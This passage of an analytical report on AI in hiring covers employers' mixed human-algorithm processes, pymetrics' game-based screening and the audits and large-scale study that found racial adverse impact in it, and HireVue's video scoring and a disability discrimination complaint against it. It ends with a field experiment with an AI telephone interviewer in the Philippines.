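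HR staff also told candidates that the games were impossible to fake. One rejected applicant opened a second account, played again and got a high score. HR treated this as cheating and rejected the applicant again. But the jump from a very low score to a high one may mean that the games reward practice or measure people unreliably. Either would be a reason to check everyone else's scores.

Researchers also report a shortage of skills more often than any other obstacle. In *AI Meets HR*, Wójcik (2025) reviewed 24 articles published between 2020 and 2024 and sorted the obstacles into 21 kinds. Nine articles mentioned a lack of technological skills before or during implementation, eight mentioned low trust in AI, five resistance to change, five the opacity of the systems, and four poor or missing data. These counts show what researchers write about, which may differ from what makes projects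 fail. The review covers HR as a whole, and eight of its articles are theoretical or are themselves reviews. Its search required words such as "barriers" or "problems", so it probably missed projects that went smoothly. The text and the table also give different numbers for how many articles Wójcik screened.

The lack of an agreed definition of good performance is not among the 21 obstacles. MultiCo's experience suggests that an employer faces this problem only when it trains or checks a model, whereas much of the research in the review concerns managers' attitudes towards adopting AI. This may explain the omission, although the problem could also be rare.

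### The mixed practice

When MultiCo's system went live in summer 2018, people took part in all four stages of selection. The algorithm scored the games, but recruiters reviewed the scores in weekly meetings and decided whom to reject. HR staff considered the algorithm's video recommendations unreliable, so they watched the recordings and marked them on a standard form. Junior managers then ran role-plays and structured interviews, and a panel of senior managers made the final choice.

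The panel received word clouds of each candidate's dominant traits. Few managers would have known how to use these, so HR helped them turn each trait into a question. For "emotionality", they might ask whether the candidate's emotions had ever got in the way. Managers now used the software's output to prompt interview questions, and the assessment depended on their judgement.

Van den Broek and colleagues attribute the mixed practice to mutual learning. Working closely with the technology made both developers and experts examine how they arrived at their own knowledge, and the developers alternated between removing expertise from the system and putting it back. This explains how the two groups came to work together, but not whether they hired better people than before, which would require performance data on hires from both processes.

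Some employers use software that learns from human corrections. A recruitment manager interviewed by Li, Lassiter and colleagues re-scored written assessments by hand, and the program learned from the changes. The manager regarded a large gap between the predicted and manual scores as a problem needing attention. Such corrections will bring the program's scores closer to the manager's, but they can't show whether the manager's scores were right.

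### Who is responsible for the result

Several months after the launch, the MultiCo data scientists who had built the algorithm discovered that recruiters had not all started using it at the same time. One recruiter had used the wrong algorithm for a week, and one group of candidates had passed to the next stage without any algorithmic check. These mistakes spoiled the analytics manager's planned comparison of candidates before and after the change. Apparently nobody had the job of checking that recruiters were using the tool as planned.

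At Digix, responsibility was divided among data scientists, legal experts and HR. The data scientists wanted as many variables as possible, including gender, which they thought could help them correct existing bias. The legal experts wanted the company to justify every variable in advance and to leave gender out. HR and the legal experts had the final say and excluded gender. When people questioned the quality of the results, the data scientists blamed the limited data or pointed out that the user made the final decision. But the recruiters who were supposed to answer for that decision had not chosen the data either.

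A vice-president of recruitment told Li, Lassiter and colleagues that the company would not release money for an assessment until occupational psychologists had checked its validity and lawyers had approved it. The company called itself risk averse. It hired for thousands of identical call-centre jobs, so it could spread the cost of the checks over many hires.

Giving one department control also has drawbacks. In *Is There Fairness in AI?* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2025), a later paper on an HR department that introduced AI in hiring, the team concludes that HR's version of fairness displaced the one that experts practised. HR's official responsibility for fairness gave authority to the software's procedures, which in turn protected HR's position. King's Business School's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) reports that HR leaders and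 AI companies can appear cautious while treating fairness as a legal and reputational risk. The researchers analysed how 41 participants, from HR staff to software suppliers, discussed AI in hiring, so their findings show more about attitudes than about hiring decisions.

### Resistance to scores and to tools

A MultiCo sales manager wanted to hire an intern who had done well in his team, but the intern had scored 30% and failed the assessment. The manager was furious and argued that human assessment should take priority. HR said it had to treat everybody consistently, which did not answer his objection that the score was wrong. Other managers feared the company would end up "cloning people". Some responded by focusing on qualities the software did not measure, such as whether a candidate let others speak. This reduced the software's influence on the final decision without anybody formally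 overruling it.

Digix tried to avoid such conflicts by choosing a method that recruiters could understand, and this was one reason the program compared words instead of using something more complex. Data scientists tested the program by comparing its top 20 CVs for a job with the recruiters' top 20, and reported an 84% match. Neither side could fully explain the remaining differences, because the recruiters relied partly on intuition. The data scientist who ran the test said that people accepted such arbitrariness from recruiters but not from an algorithm. As Cowgill's model suggests, a high match does not show that either list was good.

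The interviews by Li, Lassiter and colleagues suggest that resistance depends heavily on how the software affects a person's own job. A recruiter with 22 years' experience paid for a search tool out of pocket after the employer refused to buy it. Another recruiter used similar software as manually as possible because its top matches for a Python job included people who had barely used the language. The strongest opposition came from recruiters whose employer introduced a chatbot to ask applicants the questions the recruiters had been asking. The vice-president who described this opposition thought they probably felt threatened, but the researchers did not speak to those recruiters.

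Applicants can also force exceptions. The recruiter who had paid for the search tool found that highly skilled candidates would not complete an automated assessment, so the recruiter began asking them the questions in person. The recruiter called one of the people excused from the assessment "the best hire I made". That may well have been right, but people remember successful exceptions more easily than unsuccessful ones.

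### Do managers know something the score does not?

The sales manager had a reasonable case, because he had watched the intern do the work and the game results did not include that information. An employer that forbids overrides will lose good people if managers often have such information, but allowing overrides will make hiring worse if managers mostly act on bias or misplaced confidence. A few memorable cases are not enough to show which is true.

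*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) used records from 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers and had introduced an online job test. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The firms adopted the test at different times in different places, so the economists could compare locations with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer in the job.

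The economists then looked at exceptions, cases in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red one while a green or yellow one was. They accounted for the applicant pool, since a manager with no green applicants has to hire someone else. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner than those of other managers with similar applicants, which suggests that the exceptions did not reflect useful private knowledge. Some green applicants whom managers had initially passed over were hired later, and they tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them.

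The economists found no sign that managers were accepting shorter job tenure in return for better work, but they had output data for only some of the workers. Their results do not show that every exception was a mistake, and they may not apply to jobs such as MultiCo's traineeships, where managers spend a day with the candidates and success is harder to measure. The sales manager also knew far more about his intern than a manager learns from a short interview for a service job.

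Managers' information can be useful even when their overrides are harmful. Suppose that a score has a validity coefficient of 0.30 and a manager's impression has one of 0.19, the revised figure for unstructured interviews, and that the two are unrelated. A formula that gives each its best weight would reach

√(0.30² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.355.

For an employer that hires the top tenth of applicants, adding the manager's impression to the score would raise the expected gain in performance from 0.53 to 0.62 standard deviations. If the impression replaced the score, the gain would fall to 0.33. Adding the impression would help less if it overlapped with the score, as it often will.

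An employer that wants to use managers' knowledge in this way has to ask them to rate each candidate before they see the score, and then combine the rating and the score by a fixed rule. It can still allow exceptions for strong evidence, such as a completed internship, if it records the reason and later compares those hires with the rest. MultiCo's sales manager could not hire his intern, so the company never found out whether the manager or the test was right.

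## pymetrics: game-based screening at 156 employers

MultiCo's vendor scored applicants by how closely their game results matched those of 40 top performers. pymetrics, a startup that the software company Harver bought in 2022, sold a screening product built on the same idea to at least 156 employers. Few hiring algorithms have had as much outside scrutiny. Auditors read the source code in 2020, and a second team later obtained the outcomes of 4.2 million applications.

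### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games based on psychological experiments. In one, players popped balloons, which was meant to measure their tolerance for risk (Smith, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*). Nobody won or lost these games. The software recorded how each person played and turned the record into numerical features (64 in the version the auditors saw). Twelve of the games were the same for every job. Pymetrics kept the results for 330 days and used them to score anyone who applied for another job it screened in that time.

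pymetrics trained a separate model for each client. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the positive examples were at least 50 current employees in the role, and the negative examples were random profiles from the company's database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the standard analysis a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". Some clients divided the recommended applicants into further tiers. The models recommended 58% of applicants for the average position.

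pymetrics also tried to prevent adverse impact before it released a model. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) explains how. The training data contained no information on race or gender. A data scientist searched for combinations of features that predicted well, and tested the resulting models on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their race and gender. If any group's impact ratio was below 0.8, the model failed. The data scientist released the most predictive model that passed. If none did, a job analyst could ask the client to choose its model employees differently, and if that did not help, pymetrics released nothing.

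### What resemblance leaves unproved

A model trained this way learns what distinguishes a company's employees from other people who have played the games. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes this as sorting candidates into "in-group" and "out-of-group". The model does not learn to distinguish good employees from bad ones, because its negative examples are other players, not employees who did the job badly.

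Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections has its 50 best call-centre agents play the games. About 70% of them play cautiously, compared with 50% of the people in the database, so the model scores cautious players higher. But 70% of the insurer's worst agents play cautiously too. The model would distinguish agents from other people fairly well, but scoring caution higher would not help predict who performs well.

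People who are badly suited to a job tend to leave it or never get it, so the staff who remain may share qualities that the work needs. But they may equally share a social background, or traits the company's recruiters happened to like. Training data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a predictive study could if the employer also hired some low scorers.

pymetrics told its auditors that it did follow the performance of people its clients hired. It also showed them the results of its validation studies, but in a confidential presentation, and Wilson and colleagues urged the company to publish them. Neither they nor Bommasani and colleagues tested whether the scores predict performance. The two investigations therefore say a good deal about whom the models selected and nothing about whether the models selected well.

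### An audit the company paid for

Wilson's team at Northeastern University examined the product in the summer of 2020. pymetrics gave the auditors one blank copy of the program its data scientists used to build models and seven completed copies from client work, one of them with its full data. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they would run.

The auditors found that the code calculated the four-fifths test correctly and that race and gender were not inputs to the models. They then manipulated the employee data, as a dishonest client might, but could not produce a biased model that the code failed to flag. The software did not prevent a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading a model. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist to guard against this, which the auditors considered reasonable.

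The auditors last checked how pymetrics handled skipped games. It filled gaps in a player's record with the median value for all players, and the auditors found that the amount of missing data differed between racial groups. Filling the gaps in the bias group's data in other ways made little difference to the impact ratios. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had set out.

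The audit had considerable limits. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as a measure of fairness, and not to test groups defined by both race and gender, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job. They also left out the company's annual checks on models already in use, so the audit covered how pymetrics tested models before release but not what happened to real applicants afterwards.

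Wilson and colleagues recognized that the bias group might differ greatly from the applicants for a particular job, because it consisted of people who had applied to pymetrics' earlier clients and had chosen to answer a demographic survey. The company gave the researchers reassuring data about the group's diversity, but they could not audit its composition directly. They considered the checks on real applicants a reasonable safeguard, though they had not audited those either.

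pymetrics paid for the work. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report. The money went to the university as a grant, and all of it arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the team could discuss it publicly, but it could not stop the team from publishing. Wilson and colleagues defend the payment on the grounds that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and much of the unpaid work would fall to graduate students.

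Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) question the audit's independence in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, and Wilson sat on the executive committee of the conference that accepted it. Young and colleagues say the company defined the audit's scope, and they doubt the paper would have been submitted if the results had contradicted the company's claims. They point to medicine, where reviews have repeatedly found that company-sponsored trials tend to favour the sponsor even when the methods are sound. They also object that pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited", although its own staff had helped write the paper.

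The pymetrics audit was still unusually open for the industry. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that nondisclosure agreements almost always covered audit reports and that there were no standards for what an audit should include. One auditor told The Markup that the most common reason she lost work was that lawyers feared learning of a problem the company could not fix. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the pymetrics audit as an example of accountability done well.

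Nobody in this dispute has shown that the auditors' answers were wrong. The audit's agreed scope seems to have mattered more than the payment, although a company that pays for an audit is well placed to influence its scope. Clients who read only that the product had passed could easily assume someone had checked the results for real applicants.

### How pooling hides a disparity

pymetrics' own researchers had checked results for real applicants, and had found no gap large enough to attract legal scrutiny. But they combined applications to every job at every client. The following example, with two jobs and two groups of applicants, shows what this can do.

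| | Group X | Group Y | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 pass | 40 of 100 pass | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 pass | 60 of 100 pass | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 pass | 100 of 200 pass | 1.00 |

The ratio is well below 0.8 for both jobs, with group Y disadvantaged in job 1 and group X in job 2. Pooling the jobs cancels the two gaps and gives a perfect score, even though group Y applicants are still disadvantaged in job 1.

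Pooling results across jobs can also hide a gap in one job when no opposite gap in another cancels it. Suppose there are ten jobs, each with 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y. In nine of them, 50 people from each group pass. In the tenth, 50 from X and 30 from Y pass, a ratio of 0.60. The pooled pass rates are 50% and 48%, a ratio of 0.96.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling data from many employers is a misreading of the federal guidelines, which were written to detect discrimination by a single employer and call for analysis job by job. New York City's guidance on bias audits, however, appears to let a vendor pool data this way.

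One statistical advantage of pooling is that it can reveal a gap that runs in the same direction at every employer but is too small to detect in any one job. A vendor that wants to know how its product affects people needs both the pooled and the per-job calculations.

### Four million applications, position by position

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records for December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions. pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block or alter the findings.

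The pooled figures looked acceptable, as they had in the company's own analysis. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The team then examined each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For the second condition they used a z-test, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

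z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

In this formula, s₁ is the highest selection rate of any group, s₂ is the rate of the group being tested, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in those two groups, and p is their combined selection rate. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction only about 5% of the time. For job 1 in the example, z is 0.20/0.071, or about 2.8, so the job would be flagged. With the same selection rates but only 25 applicants in each group, z would be 1.4, which is too low to flag the job.

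Because the team tested hundreds of positions, a 5% standard could produce dozens of false alarms even if the models treated every group alike. The team therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from least to most likely to have arisen by chance and sets stricter limits for those nearer the top. With 100 positions, the limit is a probability of 0.0005 for the first result, 0.005 for the tenth, and so on. The procedure accepts the last result on the list that meets its own limit and all those above it. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

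| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction | Share of group's applications sent to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Black applicants faced adverse impact at 82 positions and White applicants at four. This pattern is closer to the ten-job example than the two-job one. Grouping positions by occupation hid adverse impact almost as much as pooling all positions did. Among computer and mathematical jobs, for instance, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although one position in six had adverse impact.

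The affected positions were popular, which is why a tenth of positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, mistakenly gives that quarter as a share of Black applicants rather than of their applications. The share of applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.7%. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group in each affected position, another 11,513 applications would have gone through, about 7% of all the applications Black applicants submitted. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figure was 29,320, or just under 4%.

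The researchers also tested the combinations of race and gender that the 2020 audit had left out. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase may come from comparing more groups, because the highest rate among eight groups tends to be further above the average than the highest among four. Few positions had adverse impact by gender alone, with 17 against women and one against men.

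### Why tested models failed in use

pymetrics (2023) told customers that it debiased every algorithm before release, and the auditors had found a working test in the code. A model can pass that test and still have adverse impact at a particular employer. It only needs a ratio of 0.8 in the bias group, so a model that scores 0.82 there will fail if the real applicants differ even slightly from the people in that group. Some clients also asked for changes to the standard procedure.

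Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith her guess was that some styles of play act as proxies for race. A friend had told her that risk looks different to someone living in poverty than to someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also pointed out that the models were trained on each firm's current staff, who were probably not very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

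pymetrics said that it retired models that failed its checks on real applicants. At the affected positions, those checks either missed the gap or caught it only after many people had applied.

pymetrics' recent figures do not show whether the problem persists. Its *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises a 2025 audit by the firm BABL AI, which checked tests that Harver ran on applications from 2024. Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main groups, at 59%, but the lowest in the earlier data. The models may have improved, or Black applicants may have applied to positions for which more people are recommended. The published figures are pooled, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. The calculation left out 317,513 applicants of unknown race, about two thirds of the total.

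### What the race data can support

Missing data affect the larger study too. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. pymetrics had told its auditors in 2020 that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but the two figures may be compatible because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. The team did not guess anyone's race, and it tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported theirs. This excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions from the comparison for Black applicants, so the 10.6% refers only to the remaining 772.

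Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted the affected people and positions. The totals are very likely too low, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who report their race play the games differently from those who don't, or if employers that collect this information differ from those that refuse.

The team also applied an American standard to a worldwide dataset. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none, so American law may not cover some of the flagged positions. Where it does apply, adverse impact can prompt an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

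They also did not know what recruiters did with the recommendations. They assumed that "do not recommend" meant rejection, since the average position drew 2,404 applications and nobody could read them all. This is plausible for such large pools, but in research they cite on smaller pools, recruiters shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time.

### Rejected everywhere

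When many employers buy from the same vendor, an applicant rejected by one of its models may also be rejected elsewhere. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms an algorithmic monoculture. Pymetrics used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company, so someone who applied for two positions that shared a model received the same score for both. Few people did so. Most of those who applied more than once were scored by different models that used the same stored gameplay.

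To judge whether these people were rejected everywhere unusually often, Bommasani and colleagues needed to know how often it would happen by chance. Their baseline supposes that a different, randomly chosen person had applied to each position. The chance that all of them are rejected is then the product of the positions' rejection rates:

baseline = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, which was the overall average, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and roughly one in 6,000 for ten. The team instead calculated the baseline from the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. It found that 10% of people who applied to four positions, and 4% of those who applied to ten, received no recommendation. The share without a recommendation was above the baseline for every number of applications.

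The 4% figure represents about 21 people, because only 522 made exactly ten applications. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom were rejected everywhere. In these data, 84% of applicants applied only once, so they could not have been rejected repeatedly.

If the games measured a quality that all these employers needed, a perfectly valid test would rightly reject the people who lacked it again and again, and the rate of repeated rejection would exceed the baseline. Repeated rejection of the same people therefore does not by itself show that anything is wrong. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they could not say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done well.

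Bommasani and colleagues tried to show that the pattern was distinctive by comparing it with a correspondence study, an experiment in which researchers send out fictitious applications and count the replies. Kline, Rose and Walters had sent about 83,000 such applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person. Of the fictitious applicants with four applications, 28.9% were rejected every time, compared with the 33.3% predicted by the baseline. Of those with ten, 3.2% were, compared with a predicted 6.4%. Both differences were consistent with chance.

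This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so rejections could hardly cluster on the weakest candidates. Real applicants differ more in ability, and their rejections might well have shown some clustering even if 108 separate human recruiters had screened them. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through several vendors' tests.

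Sharing a vendor causes some repeated rejections that differences between applicants do not explain. Every measurement contains some error, and pymetrics reused the same measurement for almost a year, so the same error could affect several applications. Suppose an applicant would pass a certain model in half of all sessions, depending on mood, distractions and luck. If two employers each tested this person in a new session, the chance of failing both would be 25%. If both used the same model and the same stored session, it would be 50%.

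### Would applying more widely help?

People might be rejected everywhere simply because they keep applying for unsuitable jobs. The researchers could test this because a model always produces the same result from the same game data. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with every available model, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Each of these people would have been recommended by at least 52 models, about 11% of the total.

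The team also simulated a more realistic search, since nobody applies for 495 jobs. For each person, it listed the models that had screened at least one other applicant for a position the person had applied for. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. The team then drew different numbers of models at random from each list. The share of people rejected by every model drawn fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

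That threshold is an average, and the least successful applicants would need to exceed it. If only 52 of the 495 models recommend an applicant, there is still about a 6% chance that 25 randomly chosen models would all reject that person. A recommendation also only puts an applicant in the pool that a recruiter may look at.

An individual employer cannot detect this kind of exclusion because it sees only the applications sent to it, but the vendor can because it holds the results from all its clients. Bana advises employers to find out whom their algorithm rejects for each position, and to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage to see how they fare. Bommasani and colleagues want vendors to report adverse impact separately for each position and legislators to consider giving researchers access to vendors' data. They worry that their results will discourage other companies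 from sharing data as pymetrics did. Harver did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026) for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

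## Automated interviews: scored video and AI interviewers

pymetrics scored the way applicants played games. Other vendors score the way applicants answer interview questions, and some employers now let software ask the questions too. Software that scores an interview passes judgement on a person, so somebody has to show that the judgement is sound. Software that only conducts the interview collects answers for a recruiter to judge, and an employer can test it by comparing the resulting hires with those from ordinary interviews. HireVue, a large American vendor of recorded interviews, ran into trouble with scoring. The best evidence on conducting comes from an experiment with about 70,000 applications in the Philippines.

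### HireVue's move from faces to words

In a HireVue interview, the applicant gets a question, has a set time to prepare and then records an answer on video. Employers can watch the recordings or have software score them. The software formerly analysed faces as well as speech, and assigned traits to applicants based on their expressions, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2021), a campaign group, the company said that its tools could measure "cognitive ability", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes".

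In November 2019 EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Bloomberg Law reported EPIC's allegation that HireVue collected thousands of biometric data points on each candidate and fed them into secret algorithms that determined the person's "employability". EPIC argued that candidates could not consent to a process that in some cases HireVue itself did not understand. EPIC's *In re HireVue* also alleges that the company falsely denied using facial recognition.

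HireVue dropped facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the decision in January 2021. Zuloaga (2021), writing for the company in *Industry leadership*, explained that for most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did, and that language models had improved so much that non-verbal data no longer added significant predictive power. EPIC noted that HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry. These reasons are compatible, since a company has little cause to defend an unpopular feature that barely improves its predictions. The European Union has since banned most software that infers people's emotions at work.

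The same announcement publicised an audit that HireVue had commissioned from ORCAA, the firm of the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but it had examined only one ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. In an article reposted by Low (2021), a critic who had seen the report objected that HireVue's wording suggested the audit had cleared much more than this, and that the audit had not covered facial analysis. As with pymetrics, the audit's scope limited what a customer could conclude from it.

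HireVue reports correlations of 0.25 to 0.49 between its interview scores and "various job-related outcomes". This is in line with the average of 0.42 for structured interviews in the benchmark table, but those outcomes may not include job performance, and the figures come from the vendor itself. HireVue also reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.74 with trained evaluators' ratings, but these show only that the software can imitate a trained rater.

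### What an interview score measures

A score labelled "conscientiousness" may instead reflect fluency, confidence or a good microphone. Ruling this out requires evidence of construct validity. The score should correlate with other measures of the same trait (convergent evidence) and correlate less with measures of different traits (discriminant evidence).

In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness) from video interviews. They collected 1,073 mock interviews with students and online workers, in three samples that each used different questions. Software extracted what people said, how they sounded and how they moved their faces and heads. The researchers trained one set of models on the interviewees' descriptions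 of themselves and another on ratings from observers who had watched the videos.

The models trained on self-descriptions showed little evidence of reliability or validity. Those trained on observers' ratings did better, and their convergent and discriminant evidence held up when the team applied the models to samples with different questions. This matters because some vendors let employers change the questions after training. The observer-trained scores also predicted academic outcomes. The team checked the reliability of these scores with 99 people who were interviewed twice, and the results were mixed. A person's interview answers can change because of practice, mood or a different choice of story, so some of that inconsistency may come from interviews in general.

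Hickman and colleagues had expected observers' ratings to be easier to model than self-ratings, because observers and software both rely on the behaviour in the video, whereas people rating themselves also draw on private thoughts. This also limits what the result means, because a model trained on observers' ratings learns how somebody comes across to them. If the observers mistake a foreign accent for a lack of confidence, the model can learn the same error.

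Even a score with good construct validity may say little about job performance. Suppose that an automated conscientiousness score correlates at 0.6 with a conscientiousness questionnaire, and the questionnaire at 0.21 with performance, the revised figure in the benchmark table. If the automated score is related to performance only through what the questionnaire measures, its validity coefficient will be

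0.6 × 0.21 ≈ 0.13.

Vendors may do better by scoring skills closer to the job, such as communication or problem-solving. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* examines such scores, designed to apply across jobs and employers, and attributes the lack of agreement about their quality to the small amount of published research.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* compared one such commercial tool with four professional recruiters on 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The tool read only transcripts, and its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with the recruiters' scores, while the recruiters agreed with one another at 0.66. Yet the tool's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting applicants' careers a year later. The recruiters' scores drifted over the working day, bunched together,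 and depended too much on the first answer. The share of women was also over ten percentage points higher on shortlists based on the tool's scores.

This result favours the software, but an applicant's later career with other employers is only a rough guide to how they would have done in this job. One of the measures is the seniority of the applicant's latest job title, so somebody who was already senior when applying would score well on it without having achieved anything since.

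### A deaf applicant's complaint

When interview software relies on words alone, its results depend on the transcript. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint against HireVue and one of its customers, the financial software company Intuit, with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Public Justice (2025), one of those groups, says the complaint alleges discrimination based on disability and race.

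The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) concerns D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked five tax seasons for Intuit, the last three as a lead on a team of about 400 tax associates, and earned a bonus every year. In 2023 she warned the head of the company's accessibility team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The next year, after her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion, Intuit told her to complete a HireVue interview.

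D.K. knew that parts of the interview would have no subtitles, so she asked for a human captioner. According to the complaint, Intuit did not provide one. It then rejected her, with feedback on her communication style that advised her to "practice active listening". She later wrote for the ACLU of Oklahoma that whoever interpreted the HireVue results did not understand deaf communication.

The complaint also argues that automatic transcription probably lowered her score. It cites a study in which several speech recognition systems did ten times worse on deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting half the words wrong on average. It alleges that Intuit had reason to know about the problem because the company's own software had misrecognized D.K.'s speech years earlier and reported that she was going off script on customer calls. Intuit responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat.

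These are one side's allegations, and neither agency had ruled on them when the groups published the complaint. The groups also inferred the part about scoring from what HireVue's platform can do and from the feedback D.K. received. If people alone assessed her recording, the argument about faulty transcripts does not apply. The argument about captions still does, because an applicant who cannot follow the questions is at a disadvantage whoever marks the answers.

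### Groups too small to test

An employer could not have found this problem by calculating impact ratios. Suppose that interview software passes half of all applicants but only a quarter of deaf ones, and that ten deaf people apply. If the software passed deaf applicants at the same rate as everyone else, three or fewer of the ten would still pass about 17% of the time, so three passes would be weak evidence of bias. The result would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if at most one of them passed. Software this biased would produce that result only about 24% of the time, so the test would usually miss the bias.

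Combining people with different disabilities gives a larger group but can hide the problem, as pooling jobs did at pymetrics. Suppose 100 disabled people apply, and the software cannot transcribe the speech of five, who all fail. If the other 95 pass at the same 50% rate as applicants without disabilities, the group's impact ratio is 0.95. Even among deaf applicants, some speak with little accent, some with a strong one, and some only sign.

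Many employers also do not know which applicants are disabled. D.K. did not ask to skip the HireVue interview because she feared asking would hurt her chances, and the invitation gave an address for technical support but none for accommodations. She could request captions only because she already knew Intuit's procedures. An outside applicant might have given up, and would then appear in the records as someone who did not finish.

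A more useful test would measure transcription errors directly. A vendor can ask people with different kinds of speech to record answers, have a person transcribe them, and count the words that the software gets wrong. Each speaker supplies hundreds of words, so a handful of speakers can reveal a serious failure. Testing still won't anticipate every applicant's needs, so before the interview starts the employer needs to offer captions, written answers or a human interviewer. The offer should go to everyone so that applicants don't single themselves out by asking.

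### An AI agent that asks the questions

The second use of software does not require a valid score from the machine. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this use with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones: 40,103 to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

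The AI agent, Anna, interviewed applicants by telephone. Speech recognition turned their answers into text, a language model composed the next question, and a synthetic voice read it out. Anna said at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, including working hours, experience and career goals. It could also ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer.

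| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Extra per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 10 |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 10 |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 8 |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the last one is about 4 to 12 extra employees per 1,000 applicants. The firm's recruiters had not expected these results. Of those surveyed, 61% expected worse interviews from the AI, and 48% expected lower retention.

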